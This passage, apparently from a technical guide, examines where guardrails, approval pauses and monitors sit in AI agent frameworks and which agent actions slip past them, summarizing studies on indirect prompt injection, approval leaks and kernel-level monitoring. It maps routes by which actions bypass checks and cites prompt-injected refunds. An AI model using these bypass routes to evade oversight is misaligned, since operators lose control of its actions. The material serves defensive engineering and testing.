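Most teams attach checks through an agent framework, and the frameworks' names for these checks can be misleading. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, an input guardrail checks what the user wrote and an output guardrail checks the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the shop builds the router, the fraud checker and the main loop as three agents that pass the conversation on in that order. Guardrails of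 either kind on the fraud checker would never run, because it is neither the first agent nor the one that produces the final output.

Tool guardrails are attached to individual function tools instead of to the agent. They run before and after each call, and can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or end the run with an error. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, from the SDK's JavaScript documentation, says they do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. A developer who has put a guardrail on every function may therefore still have none on the shell, which can do more damage than most functions. For systems with several agents, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

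In LangChain, the developer gives an agent a list of components called middleware. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes six hooks where a component can run its own code. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a ready-made component that uses these hooks to check every model call in the agent's loop. TanStack AI, a JavaScript library, lets a component pause the run at four points in each cycle of the loop. TanStack's *Lifecycle Boundaries* gives a typical question for each point, such as whether the tools may run or whether their results may go back to the model.

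| Check | When it runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, input guardrail | On the user's input to the first agent | Later agents, tool results |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, output guardrail | On the last agent's final output | Everything before it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrail | Before or after each use of one function tool | Other functions, hosted tools, built-in tools |
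| LangChain, `before_agent` and `after_agent` | Once at the start and once at the end of each invocation | The steps in between |
| LangChain, `before_model`, `after_model` and `wrap_model_call` | At every model call in that agent's loop | Model calls inside tools |
| LangChain, `wrap_tool_call` | Around every tool call in that agent's loop | Actions that don't begin as a tool call |
| NVIDIA's component for LangChain | Before and after every model call in the loop | Model calls inside tools |
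| TanStack AI | Before and after the model, before and after the tools | Whatever a tool does while it is running |

None of these checks covers the model call that the query rewriter makes inside `search`. Some actions bypass every hook in the table, and finding them requires separate methods.

The order of the components also matters. LangChain runs the hooks before a model call in list order and the hooks after it in reverse. If the list contains a logger followed by a component that removes card numbers, the logger records the prompt before the card numbers are removed. After the call, the card numbers are removed first, so the logged response doesn't contain them. A developer who tests this setup by checking a few responses will not notice that the logged prompts still contain card numbers.

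Hooks that wrap a tool call are nested, with the first middleware in the list outermost. LangChain recommends placing critical middleware first, but this can be the wrong place for a refund limit, because middleware later in the list may change the amount after it has passed the limit check.

By default, LangChain's built-in check for personal data reads only the user's messages. The developer has to switch it on separately for model responses and tool results, so a card number in an order returned by a tool otherwise reaches the model unmasked. For streamed text, the check holds back the last 128 characters until more text arrives, so it finds a card number split between two pieces. This partly solves the problem that gateways have with half-finished responses, but if a match is longer than 128 characters, its beginning may already have been sent.

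### Checks that run alongside the model

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent by default. If the check takes *g* seconds and the agent takes *a* seconds, running the check first takes *g* + *a* seconds, while running both at once takes only the longer of the two times. But the agent can then act before the check finishes, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers.

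In the kettle example, the main loop requests the refund in its third model call. If each call takes one second and the tools are fast, `issue_refund` starts after about three seconds. A check that starts with the run and takes four seconds to recognise the message as fraudulent will end the run about one second after the payment.

Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail's verdict before it starts. The shop could instead let the main loop start and have only `issue_refund` wait. `search` and `read_order` change nothing, so the shop would have nothing to undo if the verdict were bad. The customer would wait only if the check took longer than the steps before the refund.

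A guardrail can run at the right place and time and still fail. One of OpenAI's examples contains a "Math homework guardrail" that triggers when the request is *not* about homework, so the program lets the example's algebra question through and prints a message that this is unexpected. The version in OpenAI's other guide has the correct condition. In both versions, the condition is also false if the checking model returns no verdict, so the request would go ahead, as it does on most of the code paths in Gemini CLI's guardrail.

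### Comparing a check before a tool with a check after it

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) directly compares two guardrail placements. Both guardrails are language models, and neither requires changing the agent's own model.

- The Minimizer sits between the model and the tool. It reads the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes private information that the task doesn't need.
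- The Sanitizer sits between the tool and the model. It reads the user's task and the tool's result, and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction.

The main comparison used a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests. In these tests, the agent does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions.

| Check | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
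|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer did better on every measure, probably because it acts earlier in the attack. The malicious instruction enters through a tool result, and the Sanitizer can delete it before the model reads it. The Minimizer acts after the model has been misled. It can strip a stolen address from an outgoing message, but it would leave the amount in a £38 payment to the attacker because the payment tool needs it. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer prevented no more attacks and lowered success on ordinary tasks by a further 16 percentage points, because it also removed details those tasks needed.

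The Sanitizer reduced successful attacks on Agent Security Bench from 69% to 16%, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the result as perfect security across four benchmarks. They attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even when the tool does something harmless. They also added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and the Sanitizer stopped all of them without reducing task success. On AgentDojo, it reduced task success by nine points when there was no attack.

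The experiment also doesn't show whether checks in general work better before or after a tool call. The Minimizer edits arguments and never refuses a call, so the comparison doesn't cover a check that looks up the order and rejects a refund above the order's price. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also assume an honest user, while the shop's main worry is a customer who lies about a kettle. The Sanitizer checks only tool results, so it doesn't check her message.

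Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy and propose attacks that a language model rewrites after each failure. In later tests, attackers who adapted to each defense broke many that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed benchmark.

### Waiting for a person

An approval is a check in which a person decides whether to allow an action. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model outputs a call to that tool, the run stops and returns a list of pending requests and a saved state. The application can store this state and resume the run when a person has decided, perhaps the next day. This also works for tools that belong to nested agents. For security work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time.

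LangChain's version takes a list of tool names. A tool that isn't on the list runs without approval, so if the shop adds `issue_store_credit` and nobody updates the list, the agent can give credit without anyone approving it.

The reviewer's answer becomes part of the conversation, which can cause problems. LangChain has a `respond` option for tools that only ask a person a question. It warns against using this option to refuse an action, because the agent treats the reviewer's message as a successful result. If an employee responds to a refund request with "not without a photo of the damage", the model might treat the refund as paid. A reviewer can also edit the arguments, but after a large change the model may revise its plan and run the tool again. For example, if the employee lowers the refund from £38 to £20, the model may then request the remaining £18.

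### When a pause stops only one branch

Many frameworks can run several tool calls from one response at the same time. Suppose the shop adds a `send_email` tool. In one response, the main loop's model calls `issue_refund`, which needs approval, and `send_email`, to tell the customer that her money is on its way. The run pauses for an employee to review the refund, but the email goes out while the employee is reading the request. The employee then rejects the refund.

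Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, tested whether this happens in six open-source frameworks. Khan argues that operators expect four things of a stop:

- nothing that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision;
- a rejected action never happens;
- resuming the run doesn't repeat an action;
- nothing more happens after a cancellation or a timeout.

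Khan infers this from function names and vendors' descriptions, not from a formal guarantee in the frameworks. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing execution of the whole graph of steps, not one branch.

The tests use small programs with no language model. Each action writes one entry to a log, which shows whether the entry came before or after the decision.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action finished after cancellation | Action finished after a reported timeout |
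|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action has finished |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let the parallel action go ahead. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs. The cancellation failures in the Python frameworks came from tools running in a separate thread. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tested tools written for Python's built-in cooperative tasks, and cancelling those worked. A developer can therefore make cancellation work or fail by changing how a tool runs,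 without editing the code that cancels it.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A person can't stop the same-step actions by deciding quickly, because they finish before the framework hands the approval request to anyone.

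### How often models trigger the leak

The gap matters only if a single model response includes calls for both a risky action and another action. Khan ran four models 300 times each across three tasks that had produced this combination in earlier trials, and passed their responses to LangGraph. An action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

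Whenever a model produced the combination, the action ran. Khan acknowledges that this follows largely from the set-up. The test program put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another, and the earlier tests had already shown that LangGraph doesn't hold the second branch. If a shop attached the approval to `issue_refund`, the refund would be held and the other actions in the response would go ahead. The live test adds a measurement of how often models produce the combination on tasks that invite it.

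On ordinary tasks from τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. Khan found 71 responses with at least one action that would need approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more such actions into a single response in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did.

The task seems to matter as much as the model. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause this combination of requests. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o produced the combination in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none.

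Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and mishandled parallel approvals. None describes an action that ran while a person was deciding. Such cases may be uncommon, or people may not notice them. GPT-4o, which accounts for most of the leaks, dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

### Three ways to build a pause

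Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel has three options. It can make every branch with side effects wait for the decision, let some of them run during the pause, or require a separate component's approval for each action.

LangChain, which runs on LangGraph, appears to take the first option in its own approval middleware. The middleware acts after the model responds and before any tool starts, and it combines all the approvals for that response into one request. In its notes on an early change to the middleware, LangChain explained that no tool in a response can run until a person has decided on every request, which could delay a slow tool that needs no approval. Khan's result for LangGraph therefore may not apply to LangChain agents that use this middleware. In its JavaScript reference, however, LangChain describes tools that need no approval as running immediately.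 A team can check its own version by testing a response that calls one tool that needs approval and one that doesn't.

Stopping a run by hand raises the same choice of when to check. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts checking for a stop once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool run after the stop, with checking before every tool start and every new model request. It recommends testing the stop button in each phase of a run, and repeating the test thirty times while an approval is open or a hook is slow, because errors in stopping depend on timing. It also describes a fault in which an approval request stays on the screen after the stop, and the action runs if somebody clicks "Allow".

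### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix, SoundGate, uses the third option. It is a small program that runs separately from the agent, and the wrapper around each tool must get permission from it. For the kettle refund, the wrapper around `issue_refund` sends the gate a run identifier, a key such as `refund:4471`, and a note that the action needs approval. The gate then checks its rules in order.

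1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this key in this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the key, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The wrapper calls the payment provider only after a release. The framework can still start branches too early or repeat a step, but the gate stops the resulting request. When Khan routed the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, no action ran during a pause.

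The gate holds only the actions that the shop has marked as needing approval, though, and the rest of the run continues. In the earlier example, if the shop hasn't also marked `send_email`, the fifth rule releases the email while the employee is still reading the refund request. Somebody still has to decide which actions should wait for the same approval.

The second rule helps with the repeated refund that a model gateway couldn't identify. If the model issues the same refund call again within the same run, the gate matches `refund:4471` and blocks it. But the gate records only that it allowed the first call, not whether the payment went through. If that payment failed, the gate also blocks the legitimate retry.

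To measure the gate's effect on speed and task success, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop episodes with the gate and 20 without. The gate approved every write automatically, so the timings exclude the time a person would take. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. It refused none of the 20 legitimate writes. Eight of the 20 tasks had different outcomes with and without the gate, three of them better with it, and Khan attributes the differences to random variation in the model's behavior. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out a small drop in task success. A version of the gate that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it, takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

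Khan also checked the gate's logic with several formal methods and compared the real code with the verified model over 12 million random operations, without finding a difference. Earlier rounds of these checks had found two bugs. The verification covers the gate's decisions about requests that reach it.

Khan's guarantee holds only if every request reaches the gate, a requirement known as complete mediation. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but a developer has to find and wrap every tool that has a side effect. If the developer misses one, that tool acts without permission and the gate's log does not show it.

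To catch such omissions, Khan used the operating system to block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else. The block also affects wrapped tools, because the wrapper makes the payment after the gate releases it. A shop using this block would therefore need a component outside it to contact the payment provider, and that component would have to reject any payment the gate hadn't released.

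## How can a team find the calls and actions that escape a check?

Neither Khan's gate nor a model gateway logs what bypasses it, so a team can find the missed calls and actions only by comparing the log with another record. The team can use the source code or the provider's usage report to find model calls, but needs records from the operating system to find actions.

### Searching the source code

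The simplest inventory of call sites starts with a text search.

```
grep -rnE "openai|anthropic|/v1/messages|/chat/completions" shop/
```

Searching for the provider names finds code that imports a provider's library or contains its web address. Searching for the two paths finds raw HTTP requests whose server name is in a settings file. If all the shop's code used the shared client, `shop/llm.py` would be the only result. The developers would then search for every use of its `ask` function to find the call sites.

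In a large program, a text search returns too many matches. Weng and colleagues instead parsed the code of their 40 agents and followed wrappers (functions that pass a request on to another function) from file to file. They found 1,226 candidate model calls in 13.4 million lines of code. A language model classified each candidate as making a model call or only passing one on, and human reviewers checked the results. Assigning the wrappers to the call sites they served left 496 call sites. In DeerFlow, 98 candidates were reduced to 18 call sites.

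*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched public code for uses of Hugging Face's model libraries. It discarded programs that imported a library but never used it, and programs whose source code didn't reveal which model they used, which left 28,065 repositories. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of licences, but a team looking for unguarded calls should keep the programs whose model is unclear, because a call whose destination is picked at run time is easy to miss in other checks too.

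Several free tools automate the search. SafeDep's *Shadow AI Detection* describes a scanner that traces which functions call which, matches them against known AI libraries, and lists the file and line of each match. The tool in Cisco's *AI BOM* does something similar for Python and can also scan a container image, which includes the third-party packages the team installed. A later version of Cisco's tool uses a language model to confirm or remove each candidate and to look for components the scanner missed. The model could remove a real call from the inventory, so a team should also review the rejected candidates.

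None of these searches is complete. The program may load a library whose name it reads from a settings file, or build a web address from pieces. A translation service that the shop rents may call a model on its own servers, where the shop can't search the code. The nightly script may be in a different repository that the team forgot to search.

Agent frameworks also make calls hard to find, because the developer's code may contain no model call. It declares an agent with a model, some instructions and a list of tools, and the framework makes the calls. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that interprets these declarations in five frameworks. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email after a person approves. No function in the developer's code calls the email tool, so ordinary analysis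 finds no connection between the research agent and the email. AgentFlow's analyser records both the connection and the approval step on it.

For the refund assistant, such a graph could show that the fraud-checking sub-agent can reach the refund function without an approval. In 5,399 programs, Wang and colleagues found 238 cases where untrusted text could reach a powerful tool through a prompt. The graph contains everything the program permits, because only the model's answers determine what happens in a particular run.

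### Comparing the provider's count with the gateway's

The provider's usage report includes calls that a search of the source code missed, as long as they used the shop's account. Suppose the report shows 100,000 requests for October, but the gateway's log contains 96,200. The developers then ask the provider to break its count down by API key.

| Provider key | Requests counted by the provider | Requests in the gateway's log |
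|---|---|---|
| Current key, held by the gateway | 96,200 | 96,200 |
| Old key, from before the shop had a gateway | 3,800 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 96,200 |

An hourly breakdown shows that all 3,800 requests came after closing time. The developers find that the nightly script, which graded 3,800 conversations in October, runs on an old server with a key that nobody cancelled. They give the script a virtual key for the gateway and cancel the old one. If the script had used a copy of the gateway's own key, the table would have had a single row, and the developers could have identified the script only by the time of day of its requests.

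The two counts rarely match this neatly, even when no call bypasses the gateway.

| Cause | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway answers a repeated request from its own cache | The gateway logs a request that the provider never received | Count only the requests the gateway forwarded |
| The gateway retries after an error | The provider may count two requests where the log has one | Log every attempt separately |
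| The provider caches the start of a long prompt | The number of requests stays the same, but the provider splits the input tokens into cached and uncached | Add all kinds of input tokens together |
| A program uploads many requests as one batch | The gateway may log one upload where the provider counts thousands of requests | Compare batches separately |
| A request arrives around midnight | The two sides may assign it to different days | Use the same time zone and compare longer periods |

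Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the gateway answered another 3,800 requests from its cache in October and counted them, its total would be 100,000 too, and the comparison would no longer reveal the nightly script.

The data a team can compare depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's *Usage*, a report includes the number of requests in each period, and the customer can group these requests by key, project, user, model or batch. Embeddings, images and several other services have separate reports, so a team that reads only the report on text completions would miss any embedding requests made inside `search`.

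Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a usage report that counts tokens, not requests. The shop can still compare tokens key by key, but short calls are harder to notice. If the query rewriter bypassed the gateway, for example, its calls might make up 4% of the shop's requests but only 0.4% of its tokens. Usage from Workbench, Anthropic's web page for trying out prompts, appears without a key, so an employee's experiments can look like agent calls that bypassed the gateway. The figures usually arrive within five minutes of a request, soon enough for a daily alert, and the customer can get them by the minute, hour or day.

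Even if the two counts match exactly, they leave out calls made with a programmer's personal key, to another provider, or to a model on the shop's own hardware, because the report doesn't cover them. A match also doesn't show that the guardrails ran, since the gateway may have forwarded all 96,200 requests without checking their contents.

### Fifteen ways to act

Actions have no provider to count them. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, used records from the operating system's kernel instead, to measure which of an agent's actions a guardrail checks. They began with a list of the paths by which an action can reach its effect and the places where a guardrail can stand. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out which of these outcomes to expect:

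- checked, if the action passes an enforcement point;
- bypassed, if it takes effect without passing one;
- prevented, if something other than the guardrail's policy stops it, such as a firewall.

The table below gives the expected results for three placements, though some combinations depend on how the team sets up the system. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to a harness, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The gateway here sits between the harness and those servers, not between the harness and the model.

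| | Path | Example | HTTP tool gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool that works only in memory | Adding up the prices in an order | No | Checked | No |
| 2 | Operation by the harness's own process | Writing a file | No | No | Checked |
| 3 | Subprocess | Running `close_ticket.py` | No | Checked | Checked |
| 4 | Direct network connection | Uploading a file to an outside server | No | No | Checked |
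| 5 | Local helper that acts or passes the request on | Using a database on the same machine | No | No | Checked |
| 6 | Tool call over HTTP | `read_order` on a remote tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 7 | Tool call through pipes to a child process | `read_order` on a tool server that the harness starts itself | No | Checked | Checked |
| 8 | Tool call over another local channel | The same, through a local socket | No | Checked | Checked |
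| 9 | Tool that calls a tool server | `search` asking a second server for help pages | Depends | No | Checked |
| 10 | Delegation to a sub-agent | The fraud check | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| 11 | Job for a scheduler or background service | Adding an hourly task | No | No | Depends |
| 12 | Process that outlives its tool call | A script that keeps running in the background | No | No | Checked |
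| 13 | Effect of a model's reply without a tool call | Editing files according to the text of a reply | No | No | Checked |
| 14 | Protocol request other than a tool call | Reading a document from a tool server | Depends | No | Checked |
| 15 | Request from a tool server to the harness | A tool server asking for a model call | No | No | Checked |

Paths 3, 11 and 12 look alike. An ordinary subprocess (path 3) finishes within its tool call, so the check on that call covers it. A background process (path 12) keeps running after the call ends, without any new check. With a scheduler (path 11), a program outside the agent's process tree does the work later, as in the attack that AgentLoupe traced.

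Weng and colleagues found an example of path 13 in the coding agent CodeWhale, which runs a model's reply as Python whenever it contains a code block labelled `repl`. CodeWhale does this without asking for approval or using a sandbox, although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed". Path 15 is also a hidden source of model calls, because the harness sends the request but another program determines its content.

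Toyoda and colleagues did the same analysis for eight placements in all.

| Placement | Paths checked | Paths prevented | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with other outbound connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other outbound connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
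| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway for HTTP tool servers | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Paths 2, 5, 11, 12 and 15 bypass every check placed above the kernel. A kernel monitor can in principle check all of them, though it covers a scheduled job only if the job's eventual execution triggers one of the monitor's probes. The monitor can miss path 1, because a tool that works only in memory may never make a system call.

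Checks that cover more of an agent's actions receive less detail about what the agent is doing. A harness check receives the tool's name, its arguments and the session, whereas a kernel check receives file names, network addresses and process histories, mixed with events from unrelated programs. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products, mostly from documentation and source code, and found that gateways were the largest group.

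### What the runs found

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by building each placement with real software. Most runs used Pi, an open-source agent harness, with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. They used Pi's own checks for the harness and ActPlane, which enforces rules through eBPF, for the kernel. Each run had the same steps.

1. guardscope starts the guardrail and attempts an action that its policy must deny. The run continues only if the guardrail refuses the action and logs the refusal.
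2. The harness carries out 15 fixed actions. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. A separate eBPF monitor, Tracee, records what happens in the kernel.
4. guardscope compares the guardrail's log with Tracee's record and classifies each action. It accepts a denial only if the kernel record contains no trace of the action.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, made over HTTP or through pipes. The other eight were file writes, process starts, network connections and attempts to read credentials. It is a coincidence that the number of paths is also 15.

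| Placement | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Checked those over HTTP | All took effect unchecked |
| The same gateway, other connections blocked | Checked those over HTTP | Firewall prevented two, six took effect unchecked |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other connections blocked | Checked all | Firewall prevented two, six took effect unchecked |
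| Harness permissions | Checked all | All took effect unchecked |
| Harness permissions and gateway | Checked all | All took effect unchecked |
| Policy engine inside the process | Checked all, denied one | All took effect unchecked |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | Missed all | Checked seven, denied one of them, missed one |

With harness permissions and a gateway together, 8 of the 15 actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane also missed 8, but nearly all of them were different.

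ActPlane catches far less than a check in the kernel could. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) promises only that the tool checks every event delivered to one of its configured hooks, which cover starting programs, using files, opening connections and a few other operations. Apart from tool calls, the action it missed was a message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol. A program can send such a message without calling `connect`, which is probably why no hook caught it. The tool may miss tool calls for a similar reason, since a harness can send many of them through a connection or pipe that is already open.

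ActPlane was also hard to install. It failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, and on the version that worked it ran in a mode based on tracepoints. Zheng and colleagues use tracepoints to observe an operation or kill the process afterward, and a different kernel feature to block an operation in advance. In the guardscope run, ActPlane denied one action, by killing a newly started program. Killing a process after its connection has opened might be too late to stop a payment.

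### How far the results can be trusted

The runs exercised only paths 2, 4, 6 and 7. The other eleven rows of the matrix, including everything marked "depends", are based on analysis alone. The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it by studying real harnesses and comparing their proposals with those of two AI models, and this method could have missed some.

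Process starts bypassed harness permissions in every run, which seems to contradict the matrix, where those permissions are supposed to check subprocesses. The test probably didn't include path 3. The process starts would then have come from code already running inside the harness, which makes them operations of the harness's own process, path 2. This explanation fits the four paths that Toyoda and colleagues say they exercised, though they don't make the connection themselves. If it is right, the runs neither confirm nor refute the matrix on subprocesses.

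The harness can check a request from the refund assistant's model to run `close_ticket.py` before it starts the script. But if the code of `search` starts a program itself, the harness receives no request to check, even though the operating system does the same work in both cases.

Path 2 is unclear. The study's example is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, but these begin as tool calls, and a permission check can inspect the file name before the tool runs. Elsewhere, the study lists such a file name among the things a harness check can inspect. Whether these tools escape the check depends on whether one counts the request or the operation that follows. For `issue_refund`, a harness check can inspect the request and the £38, but not the connection that the function then opens to the payment provider. That is enough to enforce a refund limit as long as the function pays exactly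 the amount in its arguments.

Toyoda and colleagues underrate model gateways, the proxies that handle only model calls. They put these in the same class as having no guardrail because the proxies don't stand between the harness and its tools. But a model gateway can refuse a proposed tool call before the harness reads it, as the Inspect bridge does. The study also puts NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall, which screen model inputs and outputs, in the class that checks five paths, because they run inside the agent's process. A separate proxy that did the same screening would apparently be classed with having no guardrail.

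Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed the expected outcomes under every placement, including the kernel. For the kernel, this is true only if one reads the matrix as an upper limit, because it marks both kinds of tool call as checked and ActPlane missed all seven calls.

An action counts as "checked" if it went through an enforcement point, even if the guardrail made the wrong decision. The study replays fixed actions, so it doesn't measure how often a real agent would use each path.

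### When a second placement helps

Toyoda and colleagues conclude from the runs with harness permissions and a gateway that combining placements adds information but no coverage. Every tool call that reached the gateway had already passed the harness's check, so the gateway received no additional actions. It could inspect the final request and its headers, which may reveal that something changed on the way. The file writes and process starts bypassed both the harness's check and the gateway.

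The conclusion holds for paths that none of the combined placements can reach. The five paths that bypass everything above the kernel will bypass any combination of harness checks and gateways. But other combinations do add coverage. For example, blocking outbound connections alongside harness permissions would stop direct network traffic, which harness permissions alone do not. The matrix may also understate the coverage of the combination in the study. It lists a gateway by itself as possibly checking paths 9 and 14, depending on the set-up, but drops that possibility when harness permissions are added, although adding them shouldn't reduce what the gateway can check.

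The most useful pair of checks in these results is harness permissions and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. Harness permissions missed the eight actions that were not tool calls, and ActPlane missed the seven tool calls and the UDP message. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all but the UDP message. This count combines results from separate runs, and nobody ran the two together. Blocking outbound connections would have prevented the UDP message as well.

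Zheng and colleagues provide separate evidence that tool-call checks and kernel checks catch different things. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and had a coding agent produce 114 sequences of steps that broke them. In some sequences the forbidden step was a tool call, and in others it happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane, their kernel check, detected 77% of the violations. Three kinds of tool-call check detected 34–40%, and almost none of the best-hidden violations. The figures come from ActPlane's designers, who built the benchmark to include indirect paths.

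A check that covers more actions may still lack the information the shop needs to decide whether to allow a refund. A kernel check added to the refund assistant would detect the connection to the payment provider, including one opened by a script that never called `issue_refund`, but not the order number or the amount. It could enforce a rule that only the refund function's process may contact the payment provider, while a check inside the function enforces the £50 limit.

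### Testing that a guardrail is live

A guardrail can be in the right place and still do nothing if somebody switched it off or its rules failed to load. Toyoda and colleagues warn that a container may start before it enforces anything, so they begin their runs with an action that the policy must deny. Otherwise, an inactive guardrail would look the same as one placed where it misses the action.

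The shop can run the same kind of test by connecting the assistant to a test account at the payment provider and requesting a refund of £9,999 for an order that doesn't exist. The test passes if the guardrail refuses the refund, the log contains the refusal, and the test account receives no request. The last condition catches a guardrail that logs a refusal but still lets the request through.

Each such test covers only one route, so the developers would repeat it with a tool call whose JSON needs repair, with the fraud-checking sub-agent's direct access to the refund function, and with a script that contacts the payment provider on its own. They would also check that a legitimate £38 refund goes through, because a guardrail that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. Rerunning these tests after each release and library update would show whether an upgrade has removed a hook.

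With a live model, the tester must also make sure the model tries the forbidden action, because otherwise the guardrail has nothing to stop. HOL's *How the AI Coding Agent Runtime Security Benchmark Works* describes a test of HOL's own product, Guard. The 46 protection cases pass only when the model attempts the action and Guard stops it, and the 110 ordinary cases must finish without interruption. HOL distinguishes this test from its July 2026 study of 11 scenarios, which derived its results from documented policies and measured no live behavior. HOL acknowledges that neither is an independent assessment.

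HOL also publishes a *Non-coverage contract*, which lists what Guard doesn't cover. It states that coverage depends on the harness, its version and the type of event, and that Guard doesn't support every action in every harness. It treats fail-open cases, where an action goes ahead when the check can't run, as facts that customers should know. A team that buys a guardrail can turn such a list into test cases, starting with the gaps through which an agent could reach the team's payments or data.

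## How much of a run must a guardrail see to judge one step?

Even if every refund passes through a guardrail, the shop can refund more than it intended. Suppose the limit is £100 per refund, and a customer reports four broken appliances in one conversation, each worth £90. A guardrail that receives one refund at a time approves all four because each is under the limit, and the assistant pays out £360. To judge the third refund, the guardrail needs a record of the first two.

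### The refund ledger

The shop could add a second refund limit of £200 per session (one customer's conversation). The guardrail would then need a stored total of the refunds in each session.

```
def allow(session, amount):
    with lock(session):
        if amount > 100:                   return False
        if total[session] + amount > 200:  return False
        total[session] += amount
        return True
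```

After two refunds the total is £180. The third would raise it to £270, so the guardrail refuses it.

The guardrail adds the amount to the total before the payment goes out, and the lock makes it handle simultaneous requests for the same session one at a time. Without these precautions, if one model response included both the second and third refunds, both checks could use a total of £90 and pass. If a payment fails, the refund function has to subtract the amount from the total, or the failed attempt will use up part of the customer's limit.

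The ledger also depends on the session identifier. The fraud-checking sub-agent can issue refunds, and if it runs under its own identifier, the guardrail adds those refunds to a different total.

| Refund of £90 | Issued by | Limit per refund only | One ledger for the customer's session | A ledger for each agent's session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Main loop | Allowed | Allowed, total £90 | Allowed, main loop's total £90 |
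| Second | Main loop | Allowed | Allowed, total £180 | Allowed, main loop's total £180 |
| Third | Sub-agent | Allowed | Refused | Allowed, sub-agent's total £90 |
| Fourth | Sub-agent | Allowed | Refused | Allowed, sub-agent's total £180 |
| Paid out | | £360 | £180 | £360 |

If each agent keeps its own ledger, neither exceeds £200, but the shop loses as much as it did without a ledger. To prevent this, the harness can pass the customer's session identifier to the sub-agent along with the trace context. The guardrail should take the identifier from the harness rather than from the model's tool call, because a model that has read an attacker's instructions could put a new identifier in each request.

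A customer can also start a new total by opening a second conversation. The shop could keep a total for each customer instead, though a thief with several accounts would still get around it. Wider totals also affect a larger number of honest customers, such as one whose four appliances really did arrive broken. The guardrail might therefore hold the third refund for an employee instead of refusing it.

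### Steps that matter only later

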